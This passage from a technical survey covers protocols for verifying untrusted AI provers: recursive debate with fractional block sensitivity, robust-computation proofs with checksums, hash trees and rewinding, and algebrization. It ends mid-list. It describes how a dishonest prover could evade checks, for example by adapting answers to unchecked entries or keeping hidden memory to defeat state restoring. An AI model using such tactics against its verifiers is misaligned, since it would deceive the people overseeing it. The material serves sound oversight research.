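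Li and colleagues let Bob choose the branch again, but he chooses at random and doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In their main example, an AI system has written a social science paper that claims a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it.

Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 support her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 answers must be wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her conclusion, a single wrong answer is enough to overturn the result, and Bob's chance of finding one can be as low as 1 in 50.

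Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule. A sensitive block is a set B of sub-claims such that reversing all of Alice's answers in B changes her conclusion. For the 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the solution of a linear program, which means maximizing a sum under linear constraints. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B and

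maximize Σ w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i.

The program maximizes the total weight of the sensitive blocks while keeping the weight on each sub-claim to at most 1. With 66 supporting papers, the best solution spreads the weight evenly over all blocks of 17. The papers can carry 66 units in total and each unit of block weight uses 17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.88. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so ρ = 50.

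Multiplying the weights by ε turns them into probabilities. Each answer then changes with probability at most ε, and the conclusion changes with probability ρε. The smallest ρ for which a decomposition is stable therefore equals its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers.

Every linear program has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t_i to each sub-claim:

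minimize Σ t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the sub-claims i in B.

The solution gives each of the 66 papers a weight of t_i = 1/17 and each of the other 33 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the total.

| Rule | Alice's answers | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer if her conclusion is false |
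|---|---|---|---|
| Most are true | 66 of 99 true | 66/17, about 3.88 | at least 26% |
| Most are true | 50 of 99 true | 50 | at least 2% |
| All are true | 99 of 99 true | 99 | at least 1% |
| All are true | 98 of 99 true | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, Alice says that the overall claim is false because one sub-claim fails. If she is lying, that sub-claim must be true, so Bob knows which one to check. The same rule can therefore be very sensitive for one set of answers and completely insensitive for another.

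### Catching a lie by sampling

Before the debate, the parties agree on the rule, the number of levels d and an upper limit for ρ. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states her answer to the original claim.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the rule applied to these answers doesn't give her own conclusion, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.
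4. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim with the probabilities from the dual solution. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if the judgment matches her answer.

An honest Alice always wins if she can find decompositions within the limit and answer every sub-claim in them correctly. Her answers pass both checks, and the person agrees with her at the end.

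Now suppose her answer to the original claim is false. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing her answers in B makes all her answers correct and changes her conclusion, so B is a sensitive block, and its weight in the dual solution is at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because otherwise she would already have lost. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

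If he does, Alice must again defend a false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, with probability at least ρ^−d, she has either already lost or is defending a false answer that a person can judge. This holds whatever strategy she follows and however much computing power she has.

One run is usually not enough to catch a lie. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed chance is only 1/64. But the parties can repeat the debate and let Alice win only if she wins every run. After 293 runs, the chance of missing a lie is at most 1%. The person has judged 293 simple claims, while a full tree with 99 sub-claims per split has 970,299. Doubly efficient debate would need only one judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

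For the rule "all are true", ρ is 99 and ρ³ is 970,299, so sampling doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. A contract with 400 passages that must all be right has the same problem, with ρ = 400. If the developer only needs to know whether the lawyer would approve most of the passages, and Alice says the lawyer would approve 300, ρ is 3. Asking the lawyer ten questions would then leave less than a 2% chance of missing a false claim.

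The repeated runs also work only if an honest Alice can predict the person's judgments almost perfectly. If she mispredicts 1% of them, she wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The parties would have to tolerate some losses, so they would need more runs to distinguish her from a liar who loses one run in 64.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues claim that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters in their protocol, meaning it does best whatever the other debater does. The sampling rule depends only on the agreed rule and the answers Alice has just given, so Bob doesn't need to adapt to her strategy as he does in prover-estimator debate. They argue that this makes training easier and more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium does, but they report no experiments. The guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it holds for each individual question.

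Calling honest play "dominant" slightly overstates the result. If Bob knows which answer is wrong, he does better by picking it than by sampling. The proof shows that honest play wins almost every time after enough runs, so other strategies can do only slightly better. For Alice, the proof also requires a decomposition with a low ρ. If she knows the correct answer but has only a sensitive argument for it, she is certain to lose by playing honestly, while a lie has a small chance of surviving. A loss for Alice doesn't always mean that her answer was wrong.

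Bob has less to do than in prover-estimator debate, because he never needs to estimate whether a sub-claim is true. But he must solve the dual program, which has one constraint for each sensitive block. An arbitrary rule for 99 sub-claims could have more than 10^29 constraints. For a majority vote, the solution is obvious from symmetry, but a complicated rule would limit how many sub-claims Alice could use.

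Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural. They argue that human judgments are imprecise, so people should distrust any conclusion that one slightly wrong judgment could overturn. This makes sense for a review of the scientific literature, but not for mathematical proofs, in which one false step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical sub-claims and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence.

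### Why no checker can do much better

The protocol needs on the order of ρ^d runs to catch a lie. Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible for a given tree of claims. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice for any length of time, and is limited only to at most m oracle queries.

The proof extends the argument about the contract with 400 passages, where a verifier with ten queries had to neglect at least one passage. Here the checker has to neglect a whole sensitive block:

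1. Take a single split and suppose that the checker's queries are spread over the sub-claims in some proportion. Draw a sensitive block at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B. Each sub-claim is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, the block therefore receives at most a share 1/ρ of the queries, so some sensitive block receives no more than that.
2. In a tree with d levels, apply this at the top to find a neglected block of sub-claims, then apply it again inside each of those, and so on down to the leaves. The result is a set of leaves that receives at most a share ρ^−d of the queries. Reversing the oracle's answers on all of these leaves reverses the original conclusion.
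3. Let Alice behave the same way with the original and the altered oracle. The checker can notice a difference only if it queries one of the altered leaves, which happens with probability at most mρ^−d.

A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε for both oracles therefore needs m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d. If every split in a three-level tree has ρ = 66/17, the checker needs at least 58 queries to be right 99% of the time. The protocol with the limit set at 4 takes 293, about five times as many.

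The theorem's bound of about ρ^d queries is for Bob and the judge together, and Bob's queries stand for his own predictions of what the lawyer would say. This is consistent with the contract check, where ρ was 400 and one question to the lawyer was enough, because Bob had made up to 400 predictions before he named a passage. The theorem therefore doesn't require people to answer ρ^d questions. If Bob can predict their answers, he can make the random draws himself and ask a person only about a final claim where his prediction differs from Alice's answer.

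Two assumptions limit the result. The leaves must all be different questions, because if the 99 leaves of an "all are true" claim were the same question, one query would settle it. The oracle must also be a black box, so that the answer to one question gives no information about the others. Real judgments often overlap, and a checker who could exploit that might need fewer queries. The theorem also applies only to one given tree, and Alice may know a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

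Li and colleagues conclude that fractional block sensitivity determines exactly which problems recursive debate can solve efficiently, as long as human judgment remains a black box. They see two possible ways around this limit. A protocol might use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. Or it might open the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does when it rewrites a formula as a polynomial. They consider the second approach implausible for human judgment, because it would require something like the source code of a person's decisions, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about those decisions would be enough.

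## A single prover when the result tolerates some wrong answers

Debate depends on a second model that plays honestly. A single prover can't replace debate for every oracle, but the proofs of this don't apply to computations whose results stay the same when a few of the oracle's answers change. Chen and colleagues call such computations robust, and in July 2026 they published protocols that check them with a single untrusted prover.

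Suppose the developer only wants to know whether the lawyer would approve most of the contract's 400 passages, which means at least 201. She would in fact approve 180. To change the result to "yes", a prover has to falsify at least 21 of her answers (5.25%), and random checks easily detect lying at that rate.

### Counting wrong answers

Suppose a computation C makes ℓ queries to the oracle O, and no query depends on an earlier answer. Then C^O is ε-robust if changing up to εℓ of the answers never changes the output. With 180 approvals, the contract check tolerates 20 changed answers out of 400, so ε is 5%.

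Queries that depend on earlier answers need a more careful definition. Suppose the program first asks the lawyer 40 yes-or-no questions about the contract's terms, such as whether "delivery" includes handing the goods to a carrier. It then asks about each of the 400 passages and includes the 40 answers in every query. If the lawyer gives one false answer among the 40, the text of all 400 later queries changes. The lawyer may then answer some of them differently, but those answers can all be truthful, so only one answer is false.

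Chen and colleagues therefore sort the queries into levels, so that a query depends only on the input and on answers from lower levels. They count changes as follows:

1. Take the true queries and answers at level 1, and change some of the answers.
2. Work out the level-2 queries from the changed answers, put these new queries to the oracle, and change some of the answers it returns.
3. Continue in this way to the last level, then compute the output.

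C^O is ε-robust if the output stays correct whenever the total number of changes is at most εℓ. The knock-on effects of those changes don't count towards the limit, but the output has to stay correct despite them. In the example ℓ is 440, so for ε = 5% the output would have to stay the same even if 22 of the 40 readings were false. A computation that relies on a few early answers is therefore rarely robust.

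Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input. Taken literally, this excludes even the majority check, because for some contracts the lawyer would approve exactly 200 passages, and changing one answer would flip the result. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input the verifier is checking. This is more realistic, but the verifier usually can't tell whether its input meets the condition. For example, if the lawyer would approve 200 passages, a prover that falsifies one answer will probably get "most" accepted.

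For a count, the developer can remove this risk by demanding a margin. Suppose the prover has to show at least 221 approvals. If the lawyer would approve 200 or fewer, the prover must falsify at least 21 answers. But an honest prover can no longer establish "most" when the lawyer would approve 210.

### Why random checks aren't enough

Suppose the prover hands over a record of all 400 answers, and the developer asks the lawyer 90 of the questions, chosen at random. If more than 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that the 90 checks find no error is below 0.95^90, which is just under 1%. In general, if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, k checks find no error with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the record, so 90 checks would also be enough for ten million answers.

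But a verifier with little time can't read a record of ten million answers. It can only ask the prover for the entries it wants to check, and this lets the prover cheat in two ways.

If the prover hasn't fixed its record beforehand, it can give the true answer to every question the verifier checks and lie only in the entries the verifier doesn't check.

The prover can also record true answers to the wrong questions. If the lawyer would reject passage 273, the prover can replace it with a harmless sentence that she would approve, and she will confirm the recorded answer. The verifier would notice this if the query were copied from the contract, but if the query were the result of a long calculation, the verifier would have to repeat the calculation to know what the query should have been.

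Even with a fixed record and the right questions, the verifier must still check that the claimed output follows from the recorded answers. If the program takes a majority vote, the verifier could estimate the result from its own sample, but this doesn't work if the program processes the answers in a more complicated way.

### Proofs about an input the verifier barely reads

Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson developed interactive proofs of proximity in 2013 for claims about inputs that are too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier talks to a prover and looks up only a few entries of the input, so it can't notice a single wrong entry. The soundness requirement is therefore weaker than usual. The verifier has to reject, with high probability, only if the input differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every input for which the claim is true.

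Suppose the claim is that most of the 400 answers in a list are approvals. A list with 180 approvals needs 21 changes to make the claim true. That is more than 5% of the list, so the verifier must reject it when ε = 5%. The verifier may accept a list with 199 approvals, which needs only two changes.

The best known version lowers the error to 2^−σ by looking up on the order of σ/ε entries. The verifier can also leave all its lookups until the end of the conversation, and Chen and colleagues rely on this. In their setting the input is the record of queries and answers, which only the prover has, so the verifier can't look anything up by itself. If no query depends on an earlier answer, their protocol solves this as follows:

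1. The prover runs C^O(x) and obtains the record Q, a list of ℓ queries with their answers. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that C outputs 1 when it uses the answers in Q. At the end, the verifier announces which entries of Q it needs.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier completes the proof of proximity with them, and puts each query to the oracle to confirm the answer.
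3. The prover shows that the queries it sent are the ones C really makes on input x. This part of the computation contains no oracle calls, so the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can check it.

The prover never has to send the whole record or commit to it, because the input and the oracle already determine the true record, and steps 2 and 3 expose any entry that differs from it. The verifier therefore sees the same entries it would see by reading the true record directly. If the claim is false, C outputs 0 on the true record. Since C is robust, every record on which C outputs 1 differs from the true one in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the proof of proximity fails.

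### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Step 3 no longer works in the example with the 40 readings. Each query about a passage contains the lawyer's readings, so working out what the query should be takes 40 oracle calls.

The 40 questions about terms form level 1, and the 400 about passages form level 2. Chen and colleagues first consider a natural extension in which the prover gives a second proof of proximity after the verifier has received a few level-2 entries. This proof is for the claim that the level-2 queries follow from the level-1 record, and it leaves the verifier needing a few level-1 entries. The level-1 queries depend only on the contract, so the layer-by-layer protocol can check them.

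This version isn't sound. The second proof only guarantees that the level-2 queries follow from *some* record close to the true level-1 record. With 40 readings and ε = 5%, "close" allows up to two false readings, so there are 821 possible records, each of which may give different text for every query about a passage. The prover can wait until it knows which passages the verifier will ask about, then choose the false readings that make the lawyer's answers on those passages most useful to it. The first proof of proximity then has no fixed input, so its guarantee no longer applies. Robustness doesn't help, because it protects only the final output, not the text of the intermediate queries.

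To fix this, the prover starts by sending a checksum of each level's record. A checksum is a string calculated from a record so that two different records never have the same checksum if both are close to the same third record. Every proof of proximity must then also show that the records match their checksums.

If "close" means at most one changed entry, it is enough to know the sum of all the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position, both computed in a finite field with more elements than the record has entries. Two records that each differ from the true one in a single entry differ from each other in at most two places, say by u at position i and by v at a distinct position j. If both sums agree, then u + v = 0 and iu + jv = 0, so u(i − j) = 0. Since i and j are distinct, u and v are both zero and the records are the same. Tolerating r changed entries takes 2r sums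 of this kind, which are the standard check values of a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code.

Once the prover has sent the checksums, at most one record close to the true level-1 record still matches them. That record may contain false readings, but the prover has to choose them before it knows which entries the verifier will ask for. The level-2 queries then follow from that record, and the oracle's answers to them may contain a few further changes. Chen and colleagues define robustness for dependent queries by this same process. The output is still correct if there are at most εℓ changes in total, so a prover with a false claim has to make more changes than that and will probably fail one of the proofs.

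With d levels there are d proofs of proximity, starting from the output and working back to level 1.

### Committing to the record with a hash

Chen and colleagues also give an argument, which is shorter and cheaper but sound only against provers with limited computing power.

The prover uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry of its record to a short string, hashes these strings in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single short string, the root, is left. To open an entry later, it sends the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which is 20 hashes for a million entries. To open an entry in two different ways, the prover would have to find two strings with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

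The argument has four steps:

1. The verifier chooses the hash function.
2. The prover runs the computation and sends the root of the tree for its record.
3. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the root, and that C, when it takes its answers from this record, makes exactly the recorded queries and outputs 1. For this the parties use a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover opens them, and the verifier puts each query to the oracle.

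The word "knows" in step 3 matters because it would be useless to prove only that a suitable record exists. A root is so short that a great many records match it, including some that would support the false claim. Kilian's protocol is an argument of knowledge, so an efficient procedure could extract a specific record from any prover that succeeds. The prover can't feasibly open entries that differ from this record.

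Step 3 also handles dependent queries without recursion. The whole record has to be consistent with its own answers, so the only possible defects are answers that the oracle wouldn't give. If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong in this way, and the random checks in step 4 miss all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. Chen and colleagues state the overall error as at most 1/2, but it falls quickly with more checks. For ε = 5%, step 4 opens 40 entries, and opening 90 would bring the chance of missing all the false answers below 1%.

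The table compares the three protocols, ignoring constant factors, logarithmic factors and query length. D is the depth of the circuit, meaning the length of its longest chain of gates, and n is the length of the input. The first two protocols have error 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent queries | statistical | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
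| Queries in d levels | statistical | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Queries in any number of levels, with a hash tree | computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |

In all three protocols, the number of questions for the lawyer doesn't grow with ℓ. But the verifier's running time in the two statistical protocols contains the term εℓD, which grows in proportion to ℓ if ε stays at 5%. These two protocols therefore save the lawyer's time but little of the verifier's.

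The parties can reduce εℓ by accepting a larger 1/ε, because a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%. With a million queries, running the protocol at ε = 0.1% instead of 5% reduces εℓ from 50,000 to 1,000. But 1/ε rises from 20 to 1,000, so the lawyer has to answer 50 times as many questions. This trade is reasonable when the oracle is a database, but poor when it is a person.

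### Restoring a saved state

Checksums and hash trees both stop the prover from adapting its record to the verifier's questions. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to do this with less computation when the prover is an AI model running on a computer the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has computed its record. It asks for entry 273, restores the saved state, asks for entry 12, and so on. The model therefore answers each question from the same state, with no memory of the others.

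This fixes the record even if the model cheats. Entry 273 is whatever the model would reply from that state if the verifier asked for it, and that reply can't depend on whether the verifier also asks about entry 12. Nobody has to write down or hash the record.

Guan and colleagues call such protocols rewindable interactive proofs. The prover is a function from the messages it has received so far to its next reply, and the verifier may evaluate this function on any sequence of messages. The honest prover must succeed as usual. Soundness only has to hold against provers that are functions of this kind, but they may have unlimited computing power.

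Cross-examination in debate relies on a similar idea, using copies of a debater that can't communicate. Rewindable proofs can handle the same problems as proofs with several separated provers. Two provers can imitate a rewindable one, but less efficiently. The verifier asks one prover every question, then repeats one random question to the other and compares the replies. Rewinding stops a prover from adapting any reply to the other questions, while this comparison has only a 1 in 80 chance of catching a prover that adapts one of 80 replies.

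Because the two models are close, rewinding doesn't avoid the impossibility results. A rewindable prover can still behave as though the oracle's answer to one rarely made query were different, so the computation still has to be robust.

The protocol for robust computations has three parts:

1. The model runs the computation and records the value of every gate in the circuit, including the oracle's answers. It then encodes this transcript with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different transcripts differ in a large share of their places.
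2. The verifier reads a few places of the encoding, and of further strings that the model computes, to confirm that the encoding is close to that of a valid transcript with the claimed output. For this step the oracle gates count as ordinary inputs whose values are the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks oracle gates at random, recovers the query and the answer at each with the model's help, and asks the oracle whether the answer is right.

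The verifier restores the model's state before each reading. The transcript also prevents wrong queries, because it contains the gates that produce each query, and a valid transcript has to calculate those gates correctly.

Guan and colleagues prove the following for a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, on any input where the circuit is ε-robust. The bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

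- The honest prover always convinces the verifier. Any other prover gets a false output accepted with probability at most 1/3, and σ-fold repetition lowers this to about 2^−σ.
- The verifier's time is n + m + 1/ε, and it makes 1/ε oracle queries.
- The honest prover's time is n + m + S + 1/ε, so it does little more work than the computation itself.
- The number of rounds is log(n + m + S), and the messages have total length 1/ε.

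Unlike in the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier's time does not depend on the circuit's depth or the number of oracle calls, and the guarantee does not rely on cryptography.

The theorem assumes that the verifier has first read the whole circuit and stored a representation of it. This preprocessing takes about as long as running the computation, but the verifier does it only once and can then check the circuit on any number of inputs. The verifier can skip this step if the circuit has a short, regular description, but not for a general circuit, because two circuits that differ in a single gate may give different outputs. The theorem also assumes short queries, whose length grows only like a power of log(n + m + S). The verifier recovers each query bit by bit, so queries containing long passages of text would add to its work.

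The most important condition is that the prover has no memory outside the state that the verifier restores. If a model can write to a file, contact another program or leave a message for another copy of itself, it can keep track of earlier questions and adapt its replies. Guan and colleagues state that soundness then fails. The saved state must also include any random numbers the model will use. A developer who tests a model on an isolated machine might meet these conditions, and Guan and colleagues also suggest trusted hardware and virtual machines. A customer who reaches the model only through another company's servers can't confirm that the model's state has been restored.

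### Experiments with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues implemented their protocol and tested it on a task adapted from the first debate experiment. In that experiment, Irving, Christiano and Amodei trained a judge to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels of images in MNIST, a standard collection. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support different digits.

Guan and colleagues trained a judge of the same design and used it as the oracle. Given six nonzero pixels of an image (a "view") and a candidate digit, the oracle returns 1 if the judge would predict that digit. The judge recognizes the right digit from 59.4% of random views. Each circuit contains one image and many random views of it, and outputs whether the oracle returns 1 for the candidate digit on more than half of the views. The circuits had between 256 and about 67 million oracle gates.

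One can calculate ε exactly for these circuits by counting how many votes would have to change to flip the result for any of the ten digits. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. The verifier sampled enough oracle gates to keep the error below 2^−40, about one in a trillion, in a single run.

The table gives medians over 50 images, or slightly fewer at the two largest sizes, where some images had too few distinct views. "Direct evaluation" is the time taken to look up and count every vote.

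| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier made about 76 queries at every circuit size, because the number depends only on ε and the error bound. On the largest circuit, this was about 840,000 times fewer than direct evaluation made. Checking became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates. The circuit had to be this large because all the oracle's answers were already in a table, and each lookup took a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer required running a large model or asking a person, checking would become faster than direct evaluation on much smaller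 circuits.

The number of queries is low partly because ε is high. For ε = 5%, the same error bound would take 555 queries.

The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes but doesn't show that anyone needs it for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate a majority vote from about as many random views without any prover. The protocol is only necessary if the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later queries, and these circuits do neither. The images weren't typical, because Guan and colleagues took the first 50 whose smallest circuit accepted the right digit with ε of at least 1/8. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. Here the prover was an ordinary program, but restoring a large AI model before every reading would mean copying its state each time.

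In their other experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with a hash commitment on a computation without an oracle. They used Flock, a recent proof system for large batches of ordinary computations, here evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3. Flock starts from an interactive oracle proof and uses hash trees to fix the prover's long strings. They kept the underlying proof and replaced the hash trees with rewinding. Their prover was about 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, and took 10.6 seconds on the largest instance, compared with 19.8 for Flock.

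Only part of this gain comes from removing the hash function. The rewound prover doesn't have to finish computing its strings, because it can compute rows as they are requested. It also ran with weaker security settings, 40 bits instead of 128, which allowed arithmetic in a smaller field. Guan and colleagues justify the weaker settings on the grounds that a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees any failure, whereas someone attacking Flock can retry in private until a false proof passes.

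### Robust computations and sensitive ones

Robustness is similar to low fractional block sensitivity ρ, which recursive debate requires of arguments. Li and colleagues show in a footnote that an ε-robust computation has ρ of at most about 1/ε. The proof uses the dual program, which assigns weights to the answers so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1.

If each of the ℓ answers has weight 1/(εℓ), the total weight is 1/ε. Changing εℓ or fewer answers never changes the output, so every sensitive block contains more than εℓ answers and has weight above 1. The weights therefore satisfy the constraints, and ρ, the smallest possible total, is at most 1/ε. The same proof works when queries depend on earlier answers, as long as a block lists the places where the oracle's answer is false, given the queries that C actually makes.

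For the contract with 180 approvals, ε is 5%, so the bound on ρ is 20. The true value is 220/21, or about 10.5. The bound is higher because it weights all 400 answers equally, while only the 220 rejections are worth checking if the prover claims too many approvals.

The converse is false. If 98 of 99 statements are true and the question is whether all of them are, ρ is 1. Changing the answer about the false statement flips the result, so the computation is robust only for ε below 1/99. A debater can point directly to the false statement, which uniform random checks will probably miss.

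Another example is a tree of claims with three levels and 99 sub-claims per split, where 66 of the 99 always agree with the conclusion. Flipping the final result requires at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers among the 970,299 at the bottom, so ε is about 0.5%. A verifier would need about 900 random checks to find one of these false answers with 99% probability, compared with 293 runs of the debate protocol. The single prover also has to answer all 970,299 questions, while the debaters only open the branches they visit.

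Neither approach is a special case of the other. The debaters can invent their decomposition as they go, while in the single-prover protocols someone must write out the whole computation C before the protocol starts. Chen and colleagues list this requirement as an open problem, since it excludes tasks that people don't know how to do.

Many important tasks aren't robust. One changed answer can flip the result of the original contract check, a parity calculation, a vote of 50 to 49 or a mathematical proof with no spare steps. If one email in a company's records is enough to prove that it broke a law, a finding of "no violation" also depends on the answer about every document. So the examples that motivate these protocols may well fall outside their theorems.

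Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. This helps when a few questions have a large influence. Suppose 25 lawyers answer each of the 40 questions about terms and always agree. Their 1,000 answers and the 400 about passages make 1,400. A prover that may change 5% of these can change 70, but it must change 13 of the 25 answers about a term to overturn that reading. It can therefore overturn at most five of the 40 readings, compared with 22 when each question had only one answer.

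When a program checks whether every passage is right, asking about each passage several times protects the result against a lawyer's occasional slips but makes a deliberate lie about one passage no easier to find. If the program asks about each of 400 passages in nine different ways, and the lawyer would approve all nine, overturning one passage takes five false answers out of 3,600. The verifier would need more than 2,000 random checks to find one of those five with 99% probability, while asking about each passage once takes only 400 questions.

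## Oracles with algebraic structure, and databases turned into polynomials

A single prover can also establish results that one wrong answer would change, such as "all 400 answers are 1", if the verifier can query a low-degree extension of the oracle.

In the failed sumcheck example, the verifier lacked only f(3, 10), the value of the oracle's extension at a point whose coordinates aren't bits. If it can query f there, it gets 28 and completes the last check itself. It then accepts the honest prover's claim and rejects the cheating prover, who had announced 62. The cheating prover's chance of success falls from about 99% back to at most 4%.

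### What algebrization covers

Aaronson and Wigderson turned this repair into a general test for theorems. Let A be an ordinary oracle, defined on bit strings, and let Ã be a low-degree extension of A, whose degree in each variable stays below a fixed constant. A theorem that class C is contained in class D algebrizes if

C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every such extension Ã.

IP = PSPACE algebrizes. With access to Ã, a verifier and a single prover can decide every problem that a polynomial-memory machine solves with A, provided that the machine's queries have polynomial length. Only the last step of the protocol changes, where the verifier evaluates the arithmetized formula. The theorem that a verifier can decide every problem in NEXP with several separated provers also algebrizes.

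Only the verifier's side gets the extension, which is enough for checking a database because the computation looks up ordinary records and only the verifier needs values at other points. Aaronson and Wigderson didn't know how to prove the theorem when the polynomial-memory machine may also query Ã, because the machine could use the values in ways that ignore their polynomial structure. Fortnow had earlier avoided this problem with an oracle that includes the bits of its own extension, the extension of those bits, and so on. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) relies on a similar result, that IP = PSPACE holds for every "affine" oracle, which is built from low-degree extensions that both sides may query.

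*Affine Relativization* points out that two theorems might each algebrize while a theorem that follows from them doesn't, which is a weakness of the test as a general theory of proof methods.

Algebrization also shows what arithmetization can't prove. For some choices of A and Ã, P and NP are equal, and for others NP with A contains problems that P with Ã can't solve. A proof that algebrizes therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. It also can't settle many other open questions, such as whether coin tosses let polynomial-time programs solve more problems.

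An extension makes it easier to check a claim with a prover's help, but doesn't make it easy to search without one. Suppose a program has to determine whether A contains any 40-bit string, and a million queries to the extension have all returned 0. Linear algebra gives a polynomial that is 0 at all the queried points and takes any values we choose on all but a million of the 1.1 trillion bit strings. The values on the remaining strings may not be 0 or 1, but multiplying by a second polynomial fixes this and raises the degree in each variable to at most 2. The queries therefore don't rule out that A contains a 40-bit string.

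### Four records as a polynomial

Take a register of four companies, in which 1 means that a company holds a licence and 0 means that it doesn't. Two bits, a and b, give the number of the record. To build the extension, we multiply each entry by a weight that is 1 at its own record and 0 at the other three:

g(a, b) = 0 · (1 − a)(1 − b) + 1 · (1 − a)b + 1 · a(1 − b) + 0 · ab = a + b − 2ab.

This polynomial is called the multilinear extension because its degree in each variable is at most 1. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) calls multilinear extensions the simplest kind of low-degree extension. The table shows how each record contributes to the value at (4, 6).

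| Record (a, b) | Entry | Weight at (4, 6) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1 − 4)(1 − 6) = 15 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1 − 4) · 6 = −18 | −18 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 · (1 − 6) = −20 | −20 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 · 6 = 24 | 0 |

The total is −38, or 59 modulo 97. The formula gives the same result, since 4 + 6 − 48 = −38.

A database with N records works the same way, with log₂ N variables. Removing one variable at a time is a quicker way to calculate a value. Setting a = 4 merges the records in pairs and leaves two numbers, (1 − 4) · 0 + 4 · 1 = 4 for b = 0 and (1 − 4) · 1 + 4 · 0 = −3 for b = 1. Setting b = 6 then merges these into (1 − 6) · 4 + 6 · (−3) = −38. For a billion records, this method takes 30 rounds of halving and about a billion multiplications.

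If two people each hold half of the records in a database, each can compute one number from their own half, and the two numbers together give the value of the multilinear extension at a chosen point. So if T queries to the extension settle some question about the database, they can settle it by exchanging a few numbers per query. Aaronson and Wigderson used this to turn known lower bounds on communication into limits on what a program can learn from the extension.

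But a single query can still reveal the sum of all the entries. At the point where every coordinate is 1/2, all the weights are equal, so the value is the average of the entries. Modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, because 2 · 49 = 98. The value g(49, 49) is also 49, and multiplying it by 4, the number of records, gives 196, which is 2 modulo 97, so two companies hold licences. Similarly, one query to the multilinear extension of the lawyer's 400 answers, modulo a large enough prime, would tell the developer how many passages she approves without any prover, but whoever answers that query needs all 400 of her answers.

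### One query for a whole computation

Many programs do more with a database than count its entries. Chen and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier checks any polynomial-size computation with a single query to the oracle, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the parties can query it at every field element. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and its queries may depend on earlier answers.

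The protocol uses a polynomial commitment, a short string that binds the prover to a polynomial of limited degree. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point and prove that the value is correct. The version that Chen and colleagues use is secure if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve, so the protocol is an argument.

Suppose the oracle is a polynomial P in one variable and the computation makes S queries. The protocol then has five steps:

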